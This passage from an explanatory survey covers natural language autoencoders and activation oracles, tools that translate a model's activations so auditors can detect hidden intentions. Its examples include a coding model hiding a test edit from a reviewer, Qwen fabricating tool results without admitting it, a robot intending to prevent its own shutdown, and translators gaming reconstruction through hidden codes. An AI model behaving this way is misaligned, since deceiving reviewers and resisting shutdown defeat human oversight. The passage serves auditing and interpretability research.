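The *reconstructor* is a copy of the target's layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the explanation, which produces an activation of its own. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes, this is the activation of a model that has just read a description, not the one the researchers want to reproduce, so a final learned step converts it into an estimate of the original.

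If *a* is the original activation and *â* is the reconstruction, the loss is the mean squared distance between them:

loss = average of ‖*a* − *â*‖²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − loss / average of ‖*a* − *ā*‖²

Here *ā* is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives a score of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

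Suppose each activation has only two numbers. It is (0.6, 0.8) when a coding model is about to hide a change to a test, and (0.8, −0.6) when it is about to report the change. If both cases are equally common, the average activation is (0.7, 0.1). Guessing this average gives a squared distance from the actual activation of 0.1² + 0.7² = 0.5 in either case.

The verbalizer receives (0.6, 0.8) and writes several candidate explanations. The reconstructor turns each into an estimate.

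| Candidate explanation | Reconstruction | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| "Editing a test" | (0.7, 0.1) | 0.50 |
| "Editing a test and hiding the change" | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.04 |
| "Editing a bank's test and hiding the change" | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.04 |
| "Blue blue seven" | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 |

Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write the explanations with the smallest distances, while ordinary training moves the reconstructor's estimates for these explanations closer to the original. If the average squared distance across all activations fell to 0.15, the variance explained would be 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

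The second explanation gets a higher reward than the first because it contains the information that separates the two situations. The third gets the same reward as the second, even though the model's input never mentioned a bank, because the reconstructor has learned to ignore that confabulated detail. The fourth is a hidden code that no person could understand, but it gets the highest reward if the reconstructor has learned what it stands for.

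The verbalizer could also quote the target's input. The reconstructor has the same early layers as the target, so the same words would produce a similar activation in it. The length limit prevents the verbalizer from copying a long conversation in full, but it can still copy the last few sentences.

### The warm start

The verbalizer can't learn all this if it starts as an untrained copy of the target, because the copy has never received a later layer's activation in place of a token and produces nonsense when it does. In early experiments, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a *warm start*. They cut off passages of text at random points, and Claude Opus 4.5 writes a summary of each. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the target's activation at the cutoff, and the reconstructor learns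 to produce the activation from the summary.

The warm start is a form of imitation training, with another Claude model in place of a person. Opus sees only the text and is told to imagine what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at that point. Like the human simulator, it infers its summary from what an outside reader can see. The researchers acknowledge that the instructions are leading and introduce unknown biases. They tried to limit the problem by using mostly ordinary text, which contains no AI assistant whose thoughts Opus might try to guess.

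After the warm start, the autoencoders explain about 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. Reinforcement learning raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8, so the explanations now contain information that was missing from the imitated ones. This new information may not concern the model's reasoning. For example, on a test that used explanations to classify properties of the input, the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86% during reinforcement learning.

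The warm start also has a lasting influence. The explanations keep the style of Opus's summaries, partly because training penalizes moving too far from the starting point. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares the original autoencoder with one that had an implausible warm start. An AI judge rated only 0.7% of the second autoencoder's claims plausible after it was trained, compared with 7.6% for the original. This suggests that the reconstruction reward does not produce plausible explanations by itself, and that their plausibility depends heavily on what the verbalizer first imitated.

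Some evidence suggests that the explanations contain more than a reader's guess. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, a book's historical period and an essay writer's native language. They worded the questions in 32 ways, and for almost all of them Qwen did better when it read explanations of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The autoencoder had recovered latent knowledge that Qwen did not report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the text, did much better than Qwen did either way, so a capable outside reader could have found the same facts without the autoencoder.

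### Cost and the limits of longer training

Natural language autoencoders take a lot of compute to train and use. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or about 576 GPU-hours, to raise the variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71. Each explanation is roughly 500 tokens long, so translating every token of a 10,000-token conversation would mean generating about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to translate every token of conversations longer than this, so an auditor has to choose which parts to examine.

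Sharing and reusing the autoencoders would spread the cost of training. Anthropic has released trained autoencoders for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, which people can try on the interpretability website Neuronpedia. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina et al., 2026) found that an autoencoder can also work on lightly fine-tuned versions of its target model without retraining. Reconstruction got noticeably worse for only the largest of the four models tested. The paper also reports some success with autoencoders specialized to describe the difference between two models.

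Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce the work of reading long conversations by averaging the activations of neighboring tokens and translating the average. This worked when the information was spread over many tokens, such as when a model invented a fact and wrote it out at length. It worked less well for a secret word that showed up mainly at a single token, because averaging diluted the signal.

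They also gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers instead of one, which made it better at detecting concepts that appear early in the target's computation. In a separate experiment, they gave it activations from 12 consecutive tokens. The longest quotation in each explanation then averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. This version of the autoencoder scored about 0.8 on reconstruction, but a reconstructor that saw only the last 12 tokens of the original text, instead of an explanation, scored 0.64. Most of a good reconstruction score can therefore come from words copied from the input, although Bazzani and Mossing saw little sign that the quoting hurt the results of their other tests.

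More training does not always make the explanations more useful. During the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, scores improved on all of Bazzani and Mossing's tests. Over the next 400 rounds, the explanations got worse at revealing a book's historical period and the method behind a math answer, even though the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers suggest that training may replace information useful to an auditor with information more useful to the reconstructor.

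They reduced false claims by adding another reward. Claude Opus 4.8 compared each explanation with the preceding text and several possible continuations, then scored its accuracy. When they used this reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and hedged. Using it only for the last 50 rounds made them more accurate with little loss elsewhere. But Opus could check only claims about the text. It was instructed not to raise or lower the score for claims about the target's inner state, so the reward does not directly make statements about intentions more accurate.

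An auditor reading an autoencoder's explanations doesn't need to know what to ask, and can't prompt a false answer with a leading question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to combine this advantage with the convenience of direct questions by training verbalizers on LatentQA's data. The resulting oracles did better than one trained on the questions alone. But oracles that had first learned to predict preceding tokens were often just as good, and that first step was simpler and required fewer resources. Bauer and colleagues still expect autoencoders to become the better starting point, especially with improved questions.

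The choice of training signal thus determines both what data researchers need and how a translator can earn its reward without translating faithfully.

| Training signal | Translators | Data needed | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers known in advance | LatentQA, activation oracles | Situations with known answers, plus ordinary text for activation oracles | Recovers the surrounding text, or guesses from the question |
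| Prediction of text or behavior | Predictive concept decoders, introspective observer | Ordinary text or repeated samples of the target's behavior, plus example questions | Predicts correctly from clues that were not the target's reasons |
| Reconstruction of the activation | Natural language autoencoders | Activations from ordinary text, plus AI-written summaries for the warm start | Quotes the input, uses a hidden code, or adds false details that the reconstructor ignores |

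## Testing whether an explanation reports the model or the translator's guess

Training a translator does not guarantee that it is honest, so researchers have to test its explanations. An explanation is *plausible* if a reader who knows the situation would believe it, and *faithful* if it correctly describes the model's computation.

In the earlier example of a coding model about to edit a failing test, the translator wrote "looking for a change the reviewer will not notice". Someone who had read only the conversation might guess the same thing, because models sometimes do this when a test fails. The guess might be right, but a translator that guesses would write the same words about a model making an honest repair, and the auditor needs to tell the two models apart. A test of the translator is therefore informative only if guessing and faithful reporting would give different results.

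*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges faithfulness one claim at a time. A claim passes if it is true of the activation and grounded in it. This standard does not test what the model later does with the information. For example, an activation could contain information about the reviewer that has no effect on the edit.

A good reconstruction does not establish even this narrower kind of faithfulness. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly describing what the activation does, just as a shelf number identifies a library book without describing it. The paper compares this to how people's accounts of their own behavior can differ from the processes that produced it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites a translator built by Sviatoslav Chalnev that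 offers some early evidence of the gap between identifying and describing an activation. The translator's explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes still classified the same activations better than it did.

### Taking the activations away

The most direct way to detect guessing is to test how well a translator does without the target's activations. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) ran this control on the decoder trained on LatentQA and on Patchscopes, a translation method that inserts an activation into a language model without training that model for the task. They call information *privileged* if an investigator can get it from a model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs.

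The target read a text about, say, a country, and the translator had to name the country's currency from the target's activations. The control was the same language model, given the text and the question but no activations. With Llama-3.1-8B as both target and translator, the decoder and the control each averaged 64% over six kinds of question, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral-8B, the control averaged 68%, the decoder 61% and Patchscopes 27%. These scores show that earlier researchers could not have used these questions to detect a decoder that ignored the target's knowledge, though they don't prove that this decoder did so.

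Li and colleagues then tested whether text inversion could explain a translator's success. They trained a separate model to recover the input text from the target's activations, and gave the recovered text to an ordinary copy of Llama. This copy matched or beat the decoder on four of the six kinds of question. A translator could therefore do well by recovering the input text and answering from it, without reporting anything else about the target.

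To separate the translator's knowledge from the target's, the researchers fine-tuned target models on biographies of people who don't exist. In one version, each person's country, food and hobbies matched what their name suggested, and the translator got the country right 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled these attributes among the people, its score fell to 3%. Its answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, so it was probably guessing from the names. When the names and attributes were entirely made up, it scored zero on every question.

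The researchers also did the reverse, teaching the fantasy biographies to the translator but not to the target. A faithful translator would have scored zero, since the target contained no information about the biographies. The translator gave the answer from the biographies 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so chance might explain the lowest of these scores but not the highest.

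These experiments used small models and early methods, and newer oracles do report some privileged information. The best evidence comes from the secret-word game, in which a target learns to hint at a word without writing it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* tested four oracles on 20 such words. The oracles received no text from the target, so without the activations their input would have been the same for every word, and they could have averaged at most 5% accuracy. They named the word in 22% to 43% of cases. However, each target was trained specifically to learn its secret, and a goal that a model acquires in ordinary training may be harder to find.

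Many tests of natural language autoencoders (NLAs) lack a comparable control. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably score well on all five of their main tests, so they use the tests only to compare NLAs with one another. Bauer and colleagues advise researchers to choose tasks that a good oracle should be able to solve but that are hard for a monitor without access to the activations, and to run such a monitor to check that the tasks are hard for it.

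### Checking claims against the text

An NLA's explanation usually includes claims about the text the target has just read. Anyone with the text can check these claims, and many are false. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6's NLA on a passage about Korean historical records, the explanation named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from many explanations and compare each with the source text. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and the false claims were usually still related to the text.

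This pattern makes sense given how an NLA learns, because an invented Korean king still points the reconstructor toward Korean royal history. The researchers also deleted claims one at a time. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim worsened it more than deleting an irrelevant one. The differences were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

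The researchers also translated the last ten tokens of each passage separately and found that claims were more likely to be true when they recurred at several tokens. They therefore recommend looking for recurring themes in explanations and distrusting isolated details.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports high rates of confabulation in an outside test of four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims in the NLAs' explanations, depending on the model. In one example from the paper's own retrained NLAs, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly indicated that the passage was about someone's real name, but it offered "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

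These explanations were still informative. A language model that read only the explanation could pick the passage's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. To test whether the explanations carried more than the general topic, Lek and colleagues swapped in the explanation of a closely related text. For instance, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" share a topic but differ on who lent the book. After the warm start, the right explanation made the correct answer roughly two to three times as probable as the swapped one did. A few hundred rounds of reinforcement learning raised this to between three and eleven times.

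The 76% to 93% range probably overstates how often the explanations are wrong about the model. The judge counted a claim as unsupported if the text neither stated nor implied it, so a correct report of something the target had inferred on its own could count as a confabulation, even though an auditor would want this kind of information.

### Why training does not remove the false claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected confabulation to decline during training, because true claims help the reconstructor more than false ones. The rate stayed roughly flat, and they don't know why. The reward may explain this. A false detail, like the invented bank in the earlier example, doesn't lower the reward if the reconstructor ignores it, and one on the right theme may even help the reconstructor.

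They took the flat rate as a sign that reinforcement learning does not directly encourage confabulation. But when Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported content increased by up to 11 percentage points as reconstruction improved. The two teams used different target models, judges and definitions of a false claim, any of which may explain the disagreement.

Part of the trouble may be that true information can go unrewarded. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and always has length 1. The explanation "horizontal" is true and rules out two of the four directions. But the reconstructor has to give a single estimate, also of length 1, and left and right average to zero. Its expected squared error is 2 with or without the explanation, so the explanation earns no reward.

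Lek and colleagues propose Flow-NLA, which gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation and rewards the explanation for helping to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between up and right, the word "horizontal" is now enough to show that the original was right. On Gemma-3-12B, 61% of claims were unsupported or contradicted, compared with 78% for the standard method, while the explanations were about as useful for classifying the text. This is a clear improvement, but most claims still had no support in the text, and the new reward, like the standard one, does not require them to be true.

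### Looking for a hidden code

Even when an explanation reads well, the verbalizer and reconstructor could be communicating through features a person would overlook, such as the order of the points or an odd choice of synonyms. To test for such a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, keeping the meaning the same, then gave the altered versions to the reconstructor. If the information had been in the exact wording or order, the reconstruction should have become much worse.

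It became only slightly worse, and the gap did not widen during training. Condensing each explanation to two or three sentences caused a larger drop, as did rewriting it to remove contradictions. Both changes also remove content, so the researchers don't consider the larger drop clear evidence of a code. However, the gap for these two changes may have grown late in training, which would also be consistent with the explanations relying more on details that a sensible editor would cut.

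The test works for codes that depend on wording or order, but it can miss codes that depend on meaning. If the verbalizer regularly named a certain king whenever the text concerned any Korean court, the reconstructor could learn what the name stood for, and the name would survive translation into French. A person reading the explanation would see only a false claim. False but related claims do help the reconstructor, which suggests that something like this happens to a limited extent, though not necessarily through a systematic code.

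Sparse autoencoders provide a separate check because they analyze the same activations with a simpler method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong agreement between the autoencoders' features and the NLA's explanations. But the features tend to represent broad concepts, so they can support an explanation's general theme without confirming its details.

### Editing the explanation and steering the model

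A claim can correctly describe information in an activation even if that information doesn't affect the model's behavior. To test whether it does, researchers can change the information and see whether the behavior changes.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model typically ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's explanation of the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited this explanation, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted the original result from the edited one to get a direction, Δ. They then added this direction to the model's activation, *h*, at the line break:

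*h*′ = *h* + α × ‖*h*‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the edit. At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the original activation. At that strength and above, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were strange, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

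The choice of layer may explain some of the failures. Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5. For Haiku, the researchers used an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

Adding a "mouse" direction might make a model more likely to write "mouse" whether or not it had planned a rhyme. In another experiment, the edit did not mention the answer. The system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number, without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited explanations of the activation at the end of that line, changing the reward for even numbers to a penalty. Adding the resulting direction increased the share of odd answers more than a random direction did, and the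 model still answered with a number every time.

This is better evidence that the explanation captured something the model used to choose its answer. But the behavior was fragile. The share of even answers changed with the size of the reward and small details of the prompt, and the researchers report that the experiment does not appear to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

Both experiments support only the part of the explanation that the researchers edited. The rabbit explanation also mentioned a heading, "Foolish poetry!", that was not in the prompt, and the steering still worked. A successful edit also doesn't show that the verbalizer found the plan in the activation. If a person had guessed "rabbit" and written the explanation by hand, the reconstructor might have produced a similar direction.

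### Oracles that are confident or blind

Activation oracles answer questions, so their reliability also depends on how the auditor words them. For example, an auditor might ask why the assistant gave an answer, or whether it did so out of ethical concern. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that simple rewording shifted test scores by about 10% in either direction. The oracles also confabulated confidently. When asked about a model's response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, one produced an unrelated theory about memorable brand names.

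An auditor could cope with some wrong answers if the oracle's confidence showed which ones to doubt. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* compared five ways of measuring that confidence on the secret-word game, with 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. The ranking score in the table is the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a random wrong one, so a useless measure scores about 0.5. The ranges cover the four oracles.

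| How the auditor measures confidence | Correct answers | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the oracle for a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 |
| Compare the probabilities of five labels, from "very low" to "very high" | 22–43% | 0.64–0.81 |
| Use the probability the oracle gives its answer | 22–43% | 0.67–0.91 |
| Ask 20 times and count how often the most common answer appears | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 |
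| Have the oracle score each of the 20 possible words | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 |

The confidence scores the oracles wrote down were useless. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another was more confident on average when it was wrong. Measuring agreement across repeated samples worked much better and was also fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers with 80% agreement, for example, were right about 80% of the time. But for three of the four oracles, agreement and accuracy still differed by an average of 13 to 18 percentage points at the standard setting.

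Scoring a list of 20 candidate words worked best. When the oracles answered freely, nearly all their wrong answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password". On the same samples, scoring the candidates recovered the right word in a third to a half of cases, so the oracles had picked up information that was missing from their free answers. But an auditor looking for an unknown goal can't be sure that a list of candidates includes it. In that case, the researchers suggest using repeated sampling or answer probabilities to decide which answers to investigate first.

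Confidence scores would not help if an oracle had learned to leave something out. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) tested whether training an oracle on a particular model's activations makes it better at reading that model. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five words secret, then trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations. They trained another oracle on the activations of the original Qwen, which had no secret.

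Specializing an oracle by training it on a model with a secret word made it worse at naming secrets. Among the models that gave helpful hints and had trained only on the secret-word task, the oracle trained on the original Qwen named the secret 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret. When a model had two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on the "leaf" model tended to miss "leaf" but find "moon", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse.

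The oracle's own activations still contained the missing word, and a simple probe could identify it from them. Removing the effect of oracle training from a group of middle layers partly restored the oracle's ability to report the word. Bersia and Gaintseva conclude that training had changed how the oracle turned the information into an answer. One possible reason is that the secret was in the background of all the training activations but the training questions were about other things, so the oracle learned to disregard it.

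The experiment used one base model and five words, and the effect was much smaller for targets that had learned to refuse questions about their secret. The result is still a warning for auditors, because a model's hidden goal might likewise influence its activations across many unrelated conversations. An auditor could guard against this by also using an oracle trained on a version of the model from before it could have acquired the goal.

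### Claims about the model's thinking

Researchers can check an explanation's claims about the input against the input itself. They can't check a claim like "the model is trying to hide this change" in the same way, because nobody can observe the model's aim separately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that their analysis of confabulation covers only claims about the input text. For evaluation awareness, they instead make a situation look more or less like a test and check whether the NLA's explanations change in the expected direction.

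Bazzani and Mossing tried to test claims about a model's thinking more directly by using situations where its behavior provides the answer. In one test, they gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it made up a result without admitting it. A judge then looked for signs in the NLA's explanations that Qwen represented the result as fake, such as the phrase "mock license records". The judge raised false alarms on only about 1% of transcripts with no fabrication. But the results varied so much between training runs that they did not use this test to compare NLAs. A careful reader might also have suspected the fabrication from the transcript alone.

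Their other test was about why Qwen had answered a question wrongly. Qwen read 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. If it chose the marked option but answered correctly once the researchers removed the mark, the mark had misled it. If it gave the same wrong answer both times, the mark had not misled it. A judge had to use the NLA's explanation of the activation at the final mark to tell which case had occurred.

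This test resembles an auditor's question about motives, because the text alone does not contain the answer. It was also one of two tests on which neither training beyond the first 100 rounds nor the researchers' changes to the method made much difference. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a single activation may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. They cite an experiment by Adam Karvonen and others in which several tools that read activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether changing the prompt would change a model's behavior. Transluce's introspective observer beat a transcript reader on its own tests of behavior, but it is not limited to a single activation.

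An auditor who reads that a model is hiding something therefore has to rely on error rates measured on other kinds of claims. Those rates could overstate the risk of error, because an intention may be more like a theme than a detail, and NLAs get themes right more often. They could also understate it, because researchers can catch a translator that invents a detail, such as a king, and train it to stop, but they have no comparable way to correct one that attributes the wrong motive.

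## What has to be true for a system to have an intention

Researchers can't measure how often a translator names the wrong motive until they know what makes a motive the right one. For that they need an account of what it means for a neural network to try to do something, and philosophers haven't agreed on one even for people. Philosophers' accounts still help an auditor because they suggest tests that distinguish states a translator might describe in the same words.

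### Four states behind the same words

Suppose a coding model is about to edit a failing test, and the translator writes "the reviewer will not notice". At least four states of the model could produce this sentence.

| State | In the coding example | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| A concept the model represents | "Reviewer" and "unnoticed" are active, perhaps because the task mentions code review | Whether the same activity appears with any text about code review |
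| A fact it believes | The reviewer reads only the summary of each change | Whether the model relies on this elsewhere, such as in deciding what to put in the summary |
| An outcome it predicts | The reviewer will miss this edit | Whether the prediction changes with the evidence, for example when the reviewer asks for the full file |
| An outcome it aims at | The reviewer misses this edit | Whether the model looks for another way to hide the edit when this one stops working |

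Only the last state is an intention to deceive. A model making an honest repair may correctly predict that nobody will look at it.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) explains why a list of active concepts can't distinguish these states. The concepts "kill" and "humans" are active both in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans", so an auditor needs the whole proposition. The auditor also needs to know the system's attitude to that proposition. In the earlier example, the system may have a belief about a war or may be pursuing one. A system might also suppose something only to work out what would follow.

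A translator can also miss a tendency that the model has no concept of. Researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, an older model, that is active when the model flatters its user. Chalmers notes that a system can be sycophantic without a concept of sycophancy. Even a perfect report of everything such a system represents might omit its most worrying tendency.

### Interpreting a stranger

Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* is a strategy for predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent. The observer works out what the system ought to believe and want in its situation, then predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that a system whose behavior we can reliably predict this way really has those beliefs and desires, and that no further fact about its insides could show otherwise.

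In 1973, Donald Davidson described *radical interpretation*, in which an interpreter starts with no knowledge of a person's beliefs, desires or language and must work out all three from behavior. This is difficult because the three depend on each other. Someone who carries an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sun and want shade. Davidson's interpreter narrows the options by assuming that the person is mostly consistent and mostly right about the world.

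A year later, David Lewis instead imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a person called Karl, including what happens in his brain, and has to derive Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings from those facts. Lewis did not consider this a real-life task, because nobody has that much information about a person. But developers have nearly all the equivalent information about a neural network, as Chalmers points out, and they can rerun the network under different conditions.

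Chalmers calls the search for a system's beliefs, goals and similar attitudes *propositional interpretability*. As a concrete challenge, he proposes *thought logging*, in which a second system would list the first one's attitudes as they change. In his example, a chess program's log contains the goal of winning, an 80% confident judgment that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. A more advanced log would also show which entries were reasons for others.

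A complete log is probably impossible, since anyone who believes one thing also believes endless trivial consequences of it. Chalmers suggests logging only the attitudes that are active at a given time, or the most important ones. Even so, a thought log would label each statement for auditors as a goal, a judgment or something else, which current translators do not reliably do.

Assigning those labels requires a theory of what makes a state represent one thing rather than another. Chalmers says that most theories rely on one or both of two principles. Under the *information* principle, a state represents whatever it reliably varies with, so a neuron that responds to cats represents cats. Under the *use* principle, what a state represents depends on the behavior it leads to. Roughly, a system wants an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true.

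Most evidence about translators concerns information, which suits beliefs better than goals. For example, researchers trained probes to read the board state from a network that plays Othello. They then edited the activations so that a black piece became white, and the network chose moves that suited the new board. This is good evidence that the network had something like a belief about the board, because the activations both carried the information and guided the moves. A probe for goals would need training examples in which someone already knew the network's goal, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to get them. He expects thought logging to take decades.

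An auditor can use "intention" to mean whatever state makes a model pursue an outcome, without deciding whether the model has a mind. Chalmers uses similarly broad terms to avoid the objection that networks have no minds, and so have no beliefs or intentions to log. A thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has a goal of 70, and this description is useful whether or not the thermostat has a mind. Language models pose a further difficulty because their main action is to produce words. It may be unclear whether a model aims to write "all the tests pass" or to make someone believe it.

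### Guaranteeing the outcome

One behavioral sign that a system has an aim is that it reaches an outcome more often than chance would explain. Bengio and colleagues use a related idea in their safety argument for the Scientist AI, which covers only harms that a system could not plausibly cause by chance. If careless editing would delete a failing test in 2 cases out of 100, and a coding model deletes it in 40, something besides carelessness is probably pushing the model toward deletion.

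But this sign doesn't show which outcome the model intends. Each of the 40 deletions also shortened a file, produced a clean test report and perhaps misinformed a reviewer, so all of these outcomes occurred equally often. The auditor also has to know the 2% baseline, which may be hard to estimate for behavior nobody has seen before.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a way to separate an intended outcome from its side effects. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome *o* of its action *a* if some other action *a*′ would be at least as good for it once *o* was guaranteed:

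value of *a* ≤ value of *a*′ with *o* guaranteed

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the payout is worth 100 to Bob and losing the garage costs him 40, so burning it is worth 60 and leaving it alone is worth 0. If Bob were going to get the payout anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth 100, so he would not burn it. He therefore intended to get the payout. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still be worth 0, so he would still burn it. He therefore did not intend to destroy the car, although he knew the fire would destroy it.

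The full definition also covers people who act for several reasons. For example, Alice gives to charity to help others, impress her friends and get a tax deduction, and would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits. She might still give if she were guaranteed one of them either way, so the definition uses the smallest set of outcomes whose guarantee would change her decision. That set excludes the charity's newsletter, which she receives but doesn't care about.

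Steps toward a goal count as intended too. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and to prevent people from switching it off, because it would skip either step if that step's result were guaranteed.

Intentions in this sense depend on what the agent believes. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over that pedestrian.

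Because a model's beliefs are hard to read, Ward and colleagues also give a behavioral version, in which the investigator guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. They apply it to earlier experiments with the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin in front of the trained agent, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not enough to explain its behavior. An agent trained with coins in many places changed its route, which suggests it intended to get the coin.

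Ward and colleagues ran similar tests on GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. The researchers count this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get the user to seek medical help.

In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Read literally, this result implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized the instructions until the user named the explosive, in which case it resembles Louis. Or it may have recognized them all along, and the word "C-4" may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In that case, it may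 have intended to teach the user.

If a translator reported explosives while GPT-4 was still reading the French text, and other tests supported the report, the first explanation would become much less likely. The translator would only have to identify what the model had recognized, which is easier to check than a motive.

The behavioral test also counts a very wide range of systems as having intentions. A thermostat turns off the heating if the room is certain to stay warm, so by this test it intends to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition is this broad, and consider it more appropriate the better a system fits the description of a rational agent.

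### Why behavior does not fix a goal

Even a complete record of what an agent would do in every situation is compatible with opposite goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this for a machine that tries to infer what a person wants, but the mathematics applies to any agent. They divide an agent into two parts. The *reward function*, *R*, assigns a number to each action in each situation. The *planner*, *p*, turns those numbers into a *policy*, π, which specifies what the agent does:

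*p*(*R*) = π

The observer sees only π and has to infer *p* and *R* from it. If the agent chooses A over B, at least three explanations fit that choice.

| Account of the agent | Reward for A | Reward for B | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, wants A | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational, wants B | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Follows a rule, wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Takes A whatever the rewards are |

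Watching the agent make more choices doesn't help, because whatever it does next, the observer can give that action a reward of 1 in the first account and −1 in the second, and add it to the rule in the third. This works even for choices in experiments that guarantee an outcome, since a rule-follower's rule might be "burn the garage unless the insurance has already paid".

The test proposed by Ward and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming that the agent makes the best possible choice under every change to its situation, and changes its behavior only when it gains by doing so. They prove that, under this assumption, the behavioral test agrees with their original definition. The assumption excludes the anti-rational agent, as well as any agent that follows a rule regardless of the result.

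We could try choosing the simplest account. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Suppose the shortest program that describes the policy alone is 1,000 bits long. In any correct account, applying the planner to the reward function generates the policy. If the instruction to do this takes 10 bits, no correct account can be shorter than 990 bits, because the policy would then have a description shorter than 1,000 bits.

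All three accounts in the table come close to this minimum, at perhaps 1,010 bits each, because each consists of the policy and a short instruction. An account that people would find reasonable is probably longer. It might describe an agent that wants to help its users but is overconfident and forgets things, so it has to specify which parts of the behavior come from goals and which from mistakes. Suppose this takes 1,200 bits. Reversing all the agent's goals and having the planner pursue the opposite of each adds only two minus signs, or perhaps 5 bits.

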